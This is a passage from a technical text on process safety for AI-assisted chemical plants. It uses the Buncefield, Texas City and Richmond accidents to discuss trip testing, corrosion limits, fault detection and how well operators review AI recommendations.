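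A simpler comparison needs no flow meter. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the gauging system let an operator enter whether a tank should be filling or emptying, and could raise an alarm if the level did not move as expected. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that later versions of the system could also compare the level with filling data.

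Texas City had readings for the flow into and out of the tower, but they appeared on separate screens, and neither the display nor the start-up procedure included a balance of the two. The outflow reading was also wrong. It showed about 27 m³/h leaving through the closed outlet valve, an error that comparing the valve position with the flow would have revealed. A balance would have worked even with this error. The two readings gave a net inflow of 105 m³/h, which raises the level in a tower 3.8 metres wide by about 9.2 metres an hour. By 10:01 am the calculated rise would have equalled the level gauge's whole span, while the gauge's reading had hardly moved. The operators would then have had more than three hours to stop the feed. With the correct outflow of zero, the same calculation gives a level of about 20 metres at 11:16 am, as CSB found after the accident.

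A balance is less reliable later in the start-up, because it tracks the quantity of liquid and not its volume. By 12:42 pm it would have given about 37 metres, 6 metres too low, because the liquid had expanded as it warmed. Product began to leave the tower at 12:59 pm, and within a few minutes the outflow exceeded the inflow. A simple balance would have shown the level falling, but the tower overflowed. The hot product leaving the bottom had passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, so the contents expanded further and began to boil. An effect check without a model of this heat exchange would have allowed the outlet valve to be opened, even though opening it helped cause the overflow.

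Small errors in the flow readings also add up. A 1 per cent error at 550 m³/h comes to 55 m³ after ten hours, almost half of the tolerance in the Buncefield example. Comparing changes over the last half hour or hour is better than comparing them over the whole filling. The balance must include every outlet. Tanks at Buncefield sometimes filled from a pipeline while supplying road tankers, and a missing outflow reading would then have caused false warnings.

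### Why an automatic trip can still fail

The switch on Tank 912 was automatic and separate from the gauge, and technicians tested it periodically, but its fault stayed hidden until the tank overfilled.

The approximation applied earlier to Goteti's shutdown valve shows how much depends on testing. With λ hidden failures a year and a test every T years, it takes the midpoint between zero just after a test and about λ × T just before the next:

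average failure probability ≈ λ × T / 2

At 0.01 undetected failures a year, a trip that is tested yearly fails on average once in 200 demands (0.005). If nobody tests it for ten years, the average rises to about one in 20 (0.05), and the same hardware falls from SIL 2 to SIL 1. HSE restricts the formula to small probabilities and to trips that the plant needs at most once a year. The gauge at Buncefield stuck about once a week, and the switch was there to prevent an overflow when it did, though not every failure would have led to one.

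The failure rate used in the design may also be wrong. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, has a guideline for recording failures during operation, updating the rate and changing the test interval. For example, if 20 similar valves have four hidden failures between them in five years, the rate is 0.04 per valve per year, four times the figure above. The plant would then have to test every three months to keep the average at 0.005.

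More testing helps only if the test can find the fault. At Texas City, the drum below the stack had a high-level alarm with a float. Technicians often tested it by pushing the float up with a rod. The alarm could pass this test although the float was damaged and probably wouldn't rise properly in liquid. If yearly tests find only 80 per cent of the faults in a trip, the other 20 per cent accumulate until someone replaces or fully tests it. After ten years without a full test, the average over that period is

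0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.014

which is nearly three times the figure for a perfect test.

At Buncefield, testing the switch could disable it. If a fraction d of tests leaves a trip disabled until the next test, the average failure probability rises by about d, however often the trip is tested. If one test in ten does this, the total for the yearly example is about 0.105, and monthly tests would hardly reduce it. The next test would probably not reveal the problem, because raising the lever set off the alarm even if the lever had been in the wrong position for months. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) begin with a systematic assessment of the SIL that each site needs. That is sensible, but a higher SIL target does not ensure that technicians padlock the lever. The manufacturer later added a pin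 that stops the lever from going below horizontal, which is a better remedy than relying on every technician to remember the padlock.

At Buncefield, three alarms also relied on the same stuck gauge, so they provided no more protection than one. HSE's *Control systems* treats everything a safety function needs, including power and other utilities, as part of the safety system. By that rule, a control gauge is part of any runtime check that reads it, and the check is no more reliable than the gauge.

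### The monitoring that remains

Someone needs to check that proof tests took place and left the equipment working. The day before the Texas City explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop testing the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the start-up procedure as if they had completed the tests. Operators had also reported that the level gauge was faulty, but BP postponed the repair until after the start-up. It would be harder to sign off a test that was never done if the record had to include the level at which each alarm sounded and the position of every lever and valve afterwards. Where possible, the test should raise the actual liquid level, or reproduce its effect on the sensor, so that it covers the whole chain from the sensor onwards.

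Bypasses and missing equipment need the same attention. A trip with a failure probability of 0.005 is unavailable for the equivalent of 44 hours a year, so bypassing it for another 44 hours while the plant runs doubles the risk that it won't work when needed. At Buncefield, Tank 912 stayed in use for nearly three months in 2004 after staff knew that its earlier switch had failed, and the busy Tank 911 had no such switch for at least nine months. A plant should keep a list of disabled protections, with a time limit and a temporary substitute for each, such as a lower filling limit and manual level measurements. People can also disable safety systems deliberately, so plants need to restrict access to them and inspect them for tampering.

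An automatic comparison can show that two instruments disagree but not which is right, so the cautious response is to stop filling until someone finds out. The second instrument should preferably work on a different principle. The CSB suggests a pressure transmitter at the bottom of a tower. At Texas City, 48 metres of liquid would have added roughly 3 bar there, which an operator could hardly have mistaken for a level of 2.4 metres. Engineers should also count the disagreements. Buncefield's gauge stuck fourteen times in just over three months, which should have led to a replacement or a proper investigation, but the operations manager didn't know how often it had failed.

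Finally, someone has to monitor where relief systems discharge. The relief valves at Texas City opened and relieved the pressure in the tower, but they sent flammable liquid to a drum that could hold less than half of it. The CSB found eight serious incidents involving the drum and its stack between 1994 and 2004, including two fires. BP and the previous owner had investigated only three of them. In 2002, BP engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, which would have burned the vapour under control, but the company chose a cheaper option.

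A runtime check on the tower's feed would have had no information about the people near the stack. BP had placed office trailers as close as 37 metres from the drum because the site was convenient for contractors working on a neighbouring unit. All 15 people who died were in or around those trailers. BP's start-up review required managers to confirm that everyone not needed for the work had left the area, but nobody did the review before this start-up.

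## The Richmond refinery and damage that builds over years

On 6 August 2012, a pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, burst after 36 years of slow corrosion. A working level gauge would have given the operators at Buncefield and Texas City hours of warning, but at Richmond no permanent instrument measured the thickness of the piece of pipe that failed. The accident did not involve AI, but an AI optimiser might well recommend hotter operation or cheaper, more sulphurous crude oil, both of which speed up this kind of corrosion.

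### How hot oil thinned the pipe

The pipe carried light gas oil at about 340 °C from the side of a crude oil distillation column. Above roughly 230 °C, sulphur compounds in crude oil react with the iron in steel. This reaction, called sulphidation, thins the wall fairly evenly over a wide area, so a corroded pipe is more likely to burst than to leak through a pinhole.

The corrosion rate also depends on how much silicon the steel contains. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), carbon steel with less than 0.10 per cent silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as carbon steel with more. The specification for this pipe set no minimum silicon content. The 1.3-metre piece that burst contained 0.01 per cent silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16 per cent and had lost much less metal.

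The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's draft *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013) describes changes in operation that made the oil more corrosive. The sulphur content of the refinery's crude rose by nearly 85 per cent between 1984 and 2012, as Chevron bought more foreign oil. In 1991 Chevron shut down equipment that removed hydrogen sulphide, the most corrosive of the sulphur compounds, from this stream. The temperature of the oil leaving the column rose from 329 °C in 1992 to 360 °C in 2002.

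The pipe wall was originally 8.2 mm thick. It lost about a third of that in its first 26 years, or 0.10 mm a year, and another 57 per cent of the original thickness in the next ten, or 0.47 mm a year. The two measurements may come from different spots on the same piece, so the acceleration is only approximate, but hotter oil with more sulphur would be expected to speed up the thinning.

Throughout this time, the sulphur in the blended crude stayed within the unit's design limit. A range check on sulphur would therefore have passed every blend. Chevron reviewed each new crude before using it, but it did not consider sulphidation in those reviews, and it never reviewed the gradual rise in sulphur.

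### What the inspections missed

By 2012 inspectors were monitoring this section of pipe at 19 fixed points. Most of the older points were on elbows and other fittings, because turbulence usually wears those fastest. But fittings also tend to contain more silicon, so in this case inspectors were mostly measuring the pieces that corroded slowest. In 2011 Chevron added 12 points on straight pieces, but none on the piece that later burst.

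One inspector had found the problem in 2002, when he asked contractors measuring the elbow to measure the straight pipe on either side as well. They found that the pipe wall had lost a third of its thickness. Management praised this as "a save". But the result was entered as a note in the inspection database, not in the part that tracked the fixed measurement points, so nobody measured that section of pipe again.

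Over ten years, Chevron staff recommended at least six times that the refinery inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it with better steel. Maintenance shutdown planners decided against replacing this section because data from the fixed points indicated that it would last until 2016. In 2011, the data indicated that the wall would fall below the alert thickness of 3.6 mm before 2016. The refinery responded by lowering the alert thickness to 2.5 mm, based on a strength calculation for one small component.

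Continuous monitoring didn't help either. In 2007 Chevron fitted experimental sensors to a short stretch of the line that did not include the thin piece, and the sensors proved unreliable.

Other refineries had the same weakness. In 2002, a pipe failed at Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery after 30 years of regular monitoring. It had corroded five times as fast where it failed as at the monitored points. After the Richmond fire, inspectors examined the same line at Chevron's nearly identical El Segundo refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Cooperation with Cal/OSHA, CSB Releases Technical Report on Corrosion* reports that the thinnest part of a sample measured 3.0 mm, down from an original 8.2 mm.

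### From a drip to a rupture

At 3:50 pm on the day of the accident, an operator on a routine round found a puddle under the insulated pipe, which was dripping about 40 times a minute. No valve could isolate the pipe from the column. Inspectors told the people at the scene that the pipe was corroding but that recent measurements showed enough metal to last until 2016. The group therefore suspected local damage, such as rubbing against a support, and considered fitting a clamp. The misleading thickness data, which had already delayed the pipe's replacement, also made a shutdown seem unnecessary.

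To find the hole, firefighters tried to strip off the insulation with a pole, then by hand and finally with water jets. A small fire broke out, and they extinguished it, but the leak then grew into a spray. Managers decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours, but the pipe burst before the shutdown was complete. Hot vapour engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later, at 6:33 pm. All 19 escaped, and six employees suffered minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

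No trip measures wall thickness, and the pressure, temperature and flow in a corroding pipe can look normal until it fails. A mass balance, which compares flow meter readings, would also have missed the leak, because forty drops a minute was only about one part in 600,000 of the flow (roughly 0.12 litres an hour out of about 72,000).

### How permitted settings add up

Suppose a pipe has 6 mm of metal to spare and loses 0.2 mm a year at its usual temperature, so the margin lasts 30 years. An AI optimiser finds that the unit earns more near its upper temperature limit, where the pipe loses 0.6 mm a year. If the AI keeps the unit there, the margin lasts ten years. Every setpoint is within its range, and the pressure and temperature never come close to triggering a trip.

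| Share of time near the limit | Average loss per year | Life of the 6 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 mm | 30 years |
| 10% | 0.24 mm | 25 years |
| 25% | 0.30 mm | 20 years |
| 50% | 0.40 mm | 15 years |
| all | 0.60 mm | 10 years |

An effect check with a short horizon cannot detect the problem. The gate on Column A has a 30-minute horizon, and in that time the faster corrosion removes about 0.00003 mm. Even with a perfect corrosion model, the check could pass every action, because no single action does noticeable harm.

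Engineers can keep track of such damage by adding up the share of the equipment's life that each period uses:

damage = t₁/L₁ + t₂/L₂ + …

Here t is the time spent in a given condition and L is how long the equipment would last if it stayed in that condition. The margin is gone when the sum reaches 1. For the pipe, six years at the usual temperature and eight near the limit give 6/30 + 8/10 = 1.

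The same sum gives a rough estimate for creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. It also works for fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, if t and L count cycles instead of years. An AI that moves a valve every five minutes makes about 105,000 moves a year, while an operator who adjusts it 12 times a day makes about 4,400. The extra moves need not be dangerous, since small load changes do far less fatigue damage than large ones, but they could matter if each one heats and cools thick metal. Fouling, the build-up of deposits, also worsens over time, but cleaning can usually reverse it, unlike metal loss.

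An optimiser will avoid any of this only by chance unless its objective penalises it. Engineers could add a penalty for each millimetre of metal lost, which would discourage wasteful operation near the limit. But a penalty for gradual wear does not account for the harm a rupture would cause, so the plant also needs a firm limit.

### Limits on time as well as temperature

Refineries already have a method for setting such limits, called integrity operating windows. The American Petroleum Institute's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021) describes them as limits on process variables that can affect the integrity of equipment if the plant exceeds them for a set length of time. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) summarises the three categories of limit. Exceeding a critical limit typically causes damage within hours to days. Exceeding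 a standard limit causes damage over weeks to months, or before the next major shutdown. Informational limits cover damage over longer periods.

In 2002, an inspector at Richmond in effect identified such a limit when he wrote that carbon steel in this service should not exceed 288 °C. The line was running at about 340 °C. His finding became a recommendation for new pipe but did not restrict operation. This weakness seems common. Inspectioneering's *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (2024) says that sites often define windows without fully managing them, and then fail to maintain them.

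A runtime check can enforce a window if it keeps a record of past operation. An ordinary range check can enforce a critical limit. For a standard limit, the control system can count the hours spent in the damaging range and lower the AI's maximum setpoint once the allowed hours are used up. If the owner wants the 6 mm margin to last 20 years, the AI can spend a quarter of the time near the limit, or about 91 days a year. The counter has to include hours under manual control and keep its total when engineers restart or replace the AI. Since an optimiser may use the whole allowance every year, the owner should set an allowance that is acceptable when fully used.

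Damage can be fast even when the plant stays inside the window. Inspectioneering's *Effective Implementation and Management of Integrity Operating Windows* (2018) says damage within the limits should be predictable and reasonably slow, but the 2020 article warns that predictable damage can still be fast. The counter also relies on an assumed corrosion rate. If a low-silicon piece corrodes five times as fast as the monitored elbow, as at Salt Lake City, it loses 1 mm a year when the elbow loses 0.2 mm. Its 6 mm margin then lasts six years instead of the 30 calculated from the records.

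Only measurements of the metal can correct this. A common rule is to inspect again when half of the predicted remaining life has passed, which for the pipe means after 15 years. The rule allows for corrosion up to twice as fast as predicted. If an AI triples the rate just after an inspection, the margin runs out after ten years, five years before the next inspection. Inspection codes usually also set a maximum interval, which reduces this risk, but owners who let an AI change operating conditions should still measure sooner. After two years near the limit, the pipe would have lost 1.2 mm instead of 0.4 mm, a difference an ordinary ultrasonic gauge can detect.

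Inspectors at Richmond needed to measure every piece once, since any piece might have been low in silicon. Steel with 9 per cent chromium would have reduced this need. At the temperature of this line, it corrodes about a ninth as fast as carbon steel, and its corrosion rate varies less from piece to piece. But pipes made of it still need inspection. A few months before the Richmond accident, one failed at BP's Cherry Point refinery, where corrosive gas had collected in a line used only for start-ups.

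### Predicting wall thickness with AI

Yokogawa has developed an AI system to detect rapid pipe thinning between inspections. According to the 2021 summary by Japan's Liaison Council, one model estimates a pipe's current thickness from data such as its contents, flow, pressure and material, and a second predicts its thickness 30 days ahead. Maintenance engineers then decide whether to measure the pipe.

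If the AI predicts that a pipe is thicker than it is, the plant may not measure it and the pipe may burst. An underestimate leads the plant to pay for an unnecessary measurement. The Liaison Council therefore treats overestimates as a matter of safety and underestimates as a matter of performance. It requires developers to keep both within limits, which the summary does not specify.

A low average error is poor evidence of safety for such a system, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Suppose tests show that the AI overestimates thickness by more than 0.8 mm in only 1 per cent of cases. The plant could then order a measurement whenever the prediction falls to within 0.8 mm of the alert thickness. On a site with 5,000 measuring points, however, the AI would still overestimate by more than that margin at about 50 of them, so ordinary inspections have to continue.

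Such a test would also have overstated the AI's accuracy at Richmond. An AI trained on the monitored points would have learned mainly from high-silicon fittings and been tested mainly on them too. The pipe's material is one of Yokogawa's inputs, but the specification for this line allowed both high-silicon and low-silicon steel. The AI would probably have predicted a thick wall at the piece that burst.

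Such an error can become permanent if engineers use the AI's predictions to choose where to measure. They skip the places where it predicts plenty of metal, so they never collect the data that would correct it there. Engineers can avoid this by measuring some places at random, whatever the AI predicts, and including pieces that nobody has measured before.

### When the plant outgrows its model

The models used by an AI and its runtime check go out of date as the plant fouls and ages, just as a corrosion rate measured with the old crude is a poor guide to corrosion with the new crude.

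Repairs can be more dangerous than gradual ageing because they change the plant all at once. Suppose a reactor has an outlet limit of 400 °C. With the old catalyst, feed enters at 370 °C and the reaction warms it by 20 °C, so it leaves at 390 °C. During a shutdown, workers replace the catalyst, and the reaction then warms the feed by 40 °C. An AI trained on data from the old catalyst still recommends 370 °C. If the check uses a model fitted to the same data, it predicts 390 °C and passes the setpoint, but the outlet reaches 410 °C. An independent trip would still work because it measures the outlet temperature instead of predicting it.

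The Liaison Council's summary also includes an AI that diagnoses catalyst deterioration for maintenance planning. It lists performance requirements for this system but no safety requirements. That is reasonable for a tool that helps schedule a shutdown, but if a runtime check used the same diagnosis to predict temperatures, a wrong diagnosis could become a safety problem.

Engineers can detect gradual ageing by comparing predictions with what happens afterwards. Suppose the check's temperature predictions have a random error of about 2 °C, and fouling has added a constant error of 1 °C. One comparison can't reveal the constant error, but the random part of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons:

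random error of the average = 2 °C / √n

With 36 comparisons it is 0.33 °C, which is small enough to reveal the 1 °C error. Readings taken minutes apart tend to share the same error, so they don't count as separate comparisons. If readings four hours apart are independent, collecting 36 takes six days, so a weekly review is sensible.

If engineers retrain the model often, say every week, its predictions stay accurate as the exchanger fouls, which can hide how much cooling capacity the plant has lost. It helps to keep an unchanged copy of the model from when the equipment was last clean. Engineers can then use the current model's error to tell whether the check is still accurate, and the old copy's growing error to tell how far the plant has changed.

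### Faults that detectors barely see

Some changes hardly show up in the data. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993, is the usual test for methods that detect faults from plant data. Researchers introduce a fault into the simulation and check whether a method can distinguish the result from normal operation using up to 52 variables.

According to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026), most studies leave out faults 3, 9 and 15 because researchers widely regard them as undetectable. In fault 3, the temperature of one feed stream changes in a sudden step, and in fault 9 it varies randomly. In fault 15, the valve for the condenser's cooling water sticks.

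That study included all 20 faults and reported an average ROC-AUC of about 0.77. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty sample a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both of the study's ROC-AUC values for fault 15 were about 0.52. If the alarm scores for normal and faulty samples follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level that raises false alarms on 5 per cent of normal samples would flag only about 6 per cent of faulty ones.

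Leaving out the hard faults makes a method look better. If faults 3 and 9 also scored 0.52, dropping all three hard faults would raise the average from 0.77 to about 0.81. An owner comparing products should ask which faults the vendor's average includes.

Newer methods may do better. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports better accuracy on several difficult faults, including 9 and 15, but does not list fault 3 among them. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) tested weaker versions of faults 3, 4 and 9. A standard linear method detected none of them, and methods that allow for nonlinear behaviour did better. Studies use different data, false alarm rates and measures, so their results are hard to compare.

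These faults are hard to detect partly because the control loops compensate for them. If the feed gets warmer, the controller adds cooling and the reactor temperature hardly moves. Such a fault does little harm in the simulation, even if it is missed, but on a real plant the same compensation can use up cooling capacity that the plant will need later. A good AI controller may make the change even harder to see. Watching valve openings as well as temperatures can help, but these faults are hard to detect even though the benchmark's 52 variables include 11 manipulated variables. A sticking valve may therefore be discovered only when a technician moves it through its full range.

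Success on the benchmark is also weak evidence that a detector can catch ageing. Fault 13, a slow drift in reaction speed, resembles a catalyst losing activity, but the runs typically cover only a day or two of plant time. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one of the plant's operating modes may not work in another. An AI optimiser that moves the plant to a new operating point can therefore make the fault detector less reliable.

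### What to log and when to stop the AI

The Japanese guidelines leave the interval between re-verifications largely to the plant. The intervals and triggers below are suggestions for a continuously running unit and do not come from any standard.

| What to log | When to review it | What should end AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and measured result of each action | automatically at every check; by an engineer every week | the average error exceeds the allowance built into the check's limits |
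| Hours in each damaging range | every month, with an inspector | the time allowance is used up |
| Valve openings and cooling needed for the same production | every week | too little spare capacity for the worst expected disturbance |
| Feed composition, catalyst changes, cleaning and repairs | at every change | conditions outside those in which engineers tested the AI and the check |
| Versions of the AI, the check and all limits, with the reason for each change | at every change | a version or limit that has not passed its tests |

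The log should also mark readings at the end of an instrument's range, and a counter should treat them as over the limit. In the two years before the Salt Lake City failure, the pipe was hotter than its thermometer could measure, so nobody could tell afterwards how hot it had been.

Changes to limits need particular attention because they can make a problem disappear from the records. After Richmond, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Chevron require a technical review before anyone lowers an alert thickness. A plant should apply the same rule to the limits in a runtime check, and the reviewer should not be someone whose targets depend on keeping the unit running.

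Weekly comparisons are not enough after a catalyst change or a rebuild. The AI should first run without controlling the plant while engineers compare its recommendations and the check's predictions with what the plant does, as Yokogawa did before its first closed-loop trial. They should also replay known harmful actions through the check, using the new equipment data. Repeating the full test once a year would be sensible even if nothing has visibly changed.

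If predictions suddenly stop matching the plant, the control system should switch to a simpler controller at once. A slow drift leaves time to plan the switch for a day when experienced operators are present. In either case, the AI should resume only after engineers have found the cause, even if the error has since returned to normal.

If the AI has used up its time allowance near a damaging limit, the plant should measure the affected pipes as well as return to manual control, because manual control does not restore lost metal. It should start with the pieces that have no inspection record.

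## Operators who review AI recommendations

At Richmond, an operator on a routine round found a leak that no instrument had detected. People notice things that instruments don't measure, which is the best reason to have someone review an AI's recommendations before they take effect. But a reviewer who is short of time, or who has stopped expecting mistakes, may approve a bad recommendation as readily as a good one.

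Evonik Oxeno, a German company that makes chemicals from four-carbon (C4) hydrocarbons, uses an AI system called COMPAS to recommend operating conditions at sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Operators decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

### How COMPAS produces a recommendation

One use of COMPAS is distilling a C4 mixture to obtain 1-butene, a chemical raw material. Many molecules in the mixture are so similar that separating them takes a lot of energy, and the composition of the feed keeps changing. A conventional simulation can work out good conditions for each feed, but Evonik's *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026) explains that this can take hours, which is too slow for daily operation.

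The COMPAS engineers therefore did the slow calculations in advance. They built a simulation from physical models and measured material properties, and checked it against operating data. They used it to simulate more than a million operating scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine physics with machine learning.

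The models take in current process data and search for the operating conditions that use the least energy while keeping the product within specification. A recommendation appears on the operators' dashboard within seconds. An operator reviews it and, if it seems right, makes the adjustment.

Simulations can cover conditions that rarely or never appear in a plant's records. But a million scenarios are only enough to test ten values for each of six quantities in every combination, or about four values for each of ten quantities. The AI models also inherit any error in the simulation. Evonik reports that the simulation closely matches real operating data, but that is evidence only for conditions the plant has already been in.

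Operators usually run such plants with a margin that keeps the product within specification, and COMPAS saves energy by helping them reduce that margin. In distillation, the most likely result of a wrong recommendation is a product that fails its specification. COMPAS also optimises a process that joins butene molecules into larger ones. That reaction gives off heat, so a wrong recommendation could be more dangerous there.

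### What the 6 per cent measures

Evonik researchers published their method and results in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the paper reports that daily steam consumption in the 1-butene process fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators received the dashboard in late 2024. The product stayed within defined limits.

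Evonik gives about the same figure for specific steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. Both figures can be right if production stayed about the same. But if a plant makes 6 per cent less product with 6 per cent less steam, only its daily consumption falls. Evonik also reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8 per cent, and it expects long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent.

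Chemical Processing says only that the dashboard "was associated with" the fall in steam use. Comparing steam use before and after cannot separate the effect of the recommendations from the effects of a different feed, milder weather or repaired equipment. Operators may also have saved steam because the dashboard drew their attention to it, or because energy had become much more expensive.

Switching the dashboard off in randomly chosen weeks would be a better test. If the steam saving is 6 per cent, doing this one week in eight would reduce it by at most 0.75 percentage points, and the operators would get regular practice at choosing settings themselves. In a separate advisory-mode pilot in Singapore, Evonik and Imubit (2026) plan to establish baselines and ways of measuring results before anyone decides on further use.

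To learn whether the review works, the company would need to record how many recommendations the operators rejected, why, and how many they should have rejected but didn't. Even a well-measured saving would not show whether the review works.

These records matter because Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. This could mean closed loop, or it could mean that a recommended value appears next to the present one and an operator accepts it with a click, which would still be advisory mode. Even accepting values with a click would remove a small safeguard, since an operator who enters a number by hand at least has to look at it. In closed loop, automatic checks would have to catch every error that operators now catch.

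### Early warnings at Port Arthur

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant warns operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. TotalEnergies is piloting it on a delayed coking unit at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The unit heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The trade publication BIC Magazine reports that the system has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, perhaps because it combines both companies' results.

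The published results are preliminary and come from the companies involved. They include the average warning time, 12 minutes, but not the range. Four warnings of two minutes and one of 52 would give the same average, and two minutes may be too short for an operator to do anything useful.

The reports also omit the number of false warnings. If, for example, the pilot lasted 100 days and the system gave one false warning per 12-hour shift, operators would have received 200 false warnings and five real ones, so only one warning in 41 would have been worth acting on.

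The reports also omit how many events the system missed. Even if it forecast all five events that occurred, that would be weak evidence that it rarely misses events, because a system that misses 45 per cent of them would still catch five in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Missed warnings may also do more harm over time. At first, operators who get no warning still watch the unit as closely as before. If they learn to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, they may watch it less closely.

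It is also hard to tell whether a forecast was right once someone has acted on it. If the operator lowers the feed and no alarm sounds, either the action worked or the alarm would not have sounded anyway. The refinery could check the assistant's accuracy by running it for some months without showing operators its forecasts, then comparing those forecasts with the alarms that followed.

### What an operator can catch

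A runtime check uses only the data that engineers have connected to it. Operators also learn about the plant from shift handovers, radio calls and maintenance permits. Suppose the AI recommends switching to a standby pump that a mechanic has opened for repair. The control system may list the pump as available, but the operator who signed the repair permit will reject the recommendation. If contractors are working beside a pipe, the operator might also postpone a pressure increase that looks harmless.

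Operators can also recognise a recommendation that makes no sense for the current feed. For example, the tank farm may phone to say that it has switched tanks, but the plant's analyser may go on showing the old feed for half an hour. During that time the AI recommends settings for the old feed, and an effect check that uses the same analyser passes them.

Control-room operators learn about smells, unusual noises and small leaks only from people out in the plant. A company that reduces field rounds because the AI seems to be running the plant well therefore also weakens the operators' review of the AI's recommendations.

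Software can do part of the operator's review. If the plant keeps its work permits electronically, a check could block any recommendation that involves equipment under repair, which would help when the operator forgets about the repair. The check could not use information that nobody has recorded. Operators' doubts are not always right, however. At Yokkaichi, operators asked whether they could stop the AI because its valve moves were so unusual, but the companies reported no problems from those moves.

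### Experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice on 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students. Each volunteer ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and dealt with three faults. The plant had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. All the volunteers had written procedures on screen, and 25 also had an AI system that identified the fault, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

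The AI used a probabilistic model of the plant to identify the fault and recommend a range for each setting, then used a program trained by reinforcement learning to choose an exact value. When the automatic nitrogen supply to the methanol tank failed, the plant model recommended a flow between 4 and 7 m³/h, and the trained program chose 5.6. If the program's value had been outside the range, the system would have used the plant model's recommendation instead. This runtime check happens inside the advice system, and the operator sees only the result.

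*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four levels of support using the same simulator and faults. The first group had paper procedures and unsorted alarms. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI system as well. The analysis covered 87 of the 92 participants. The table shows the statistically significant differences when the experimenters added alarm prioritisation and when they added AI.

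| Fault | Adding alarm prioritisation | Adding AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | fewer alarms, more of them acknowledged | fewer alarms, faster reaction and recovery |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | no difference | fewer alarms, faster and more accurate response, milder consequences |
| Cooling control fails, with a flood of alarms | fewer errors, reactor stable for longer, but less accurate settings | more alarms acknowledged |

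The AI helped most with the two easier faults. In the hardest scenario, participants could not repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with it. The AI made little measurable difference in that scenario, but prioritising the alarms reduced errors. The alarm result is less certain than it looks because Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests for each comparison, and one or two would probably appear significant by chance.

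The share of participants who made an error was not significantly lower with AI advice in any of the three scenarios, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. With 21 people in each of the two groups, it would probably have missed even a fall in the error rate from 40 to 20 per cent.

In the 2024 study, the experimenters asked participants during the task about the present state of the plant and what would happen next. The group with AI support scored lower, but the groups did not differ significantly when participants rated their own awareness afterwards. Operators with AI support may therefore lose track of the plant without realising it, which is particularly important when they have to review the AI's recommendations.

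Mietkiewicz and colleagues also conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their evidence is weaker. Participants with AI support felt less frustrated and had a somewhat lower heart rate, but their overall workload score did not differ significantly from the other group's.

The two studies are probably not independent. Both compared 21 people with AI advice to 21 without it on the same simulator, so they may well describe many of the same participants. Most participants were students, and a short session can't show how people act after months of good advice. Neither study describes a test with deliberately dangerous advice, so the results show how AI affects people's response to a fault, but not how well people catch the AI's mistakes.

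### Why operators miss bad advice

If an AI makes a recommendation every five minutes, an operator receives 144 in a 12-hour shift. Checking each one properly, at two minutes apiece, would take almost five hours. Few operators can spare that much time, so they will approve many recommendations after a glance.

Giving operators fewer recommendations leaves them more time to review each one, but does not prevent them from accepting recommendations out of habit. Suppose an operator receives 12 in a shift and one in 500 is harmful. The operator will see a harmful one about once every 42 shifts, and until then accepting every recommendation will almost always have been right. *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) recommends manageable workloads and evidence behind each AI warning to protect against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

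Habitual acceptance is hard to detect in the plant's records. If operators accept 98 per cent of recommendations, the AI may be very good or the operators may have stopped checking. Response time is a slightly better clue, since nobody can compare a recommendation with the plant's condition in two seconds. But a slow response doesn't prove that the operator checked carefully, because they may have been on the telephone.

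Operators have the least time to review AI recommendations during a flood of alarms, when they are also most inclined to follow them. The AI is more likely to be wrong then, even if its advice works well in normal operation, because an upset can take the plant outside the conditions in the AI's training data.

Operators also get less practice. Amazu and colleagues describe how operators who mainly monitor an automated plant can become disengaged, then suddenly have to take over when the automation fails. Operators who use COMPAS still make the adjustments themselves, which keeps some skills in use. But the system now works out the best setting for each feed, and operators need to be able to do that themselves to recognise a bad recommendation.

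### Whether human review counts as a protection layer

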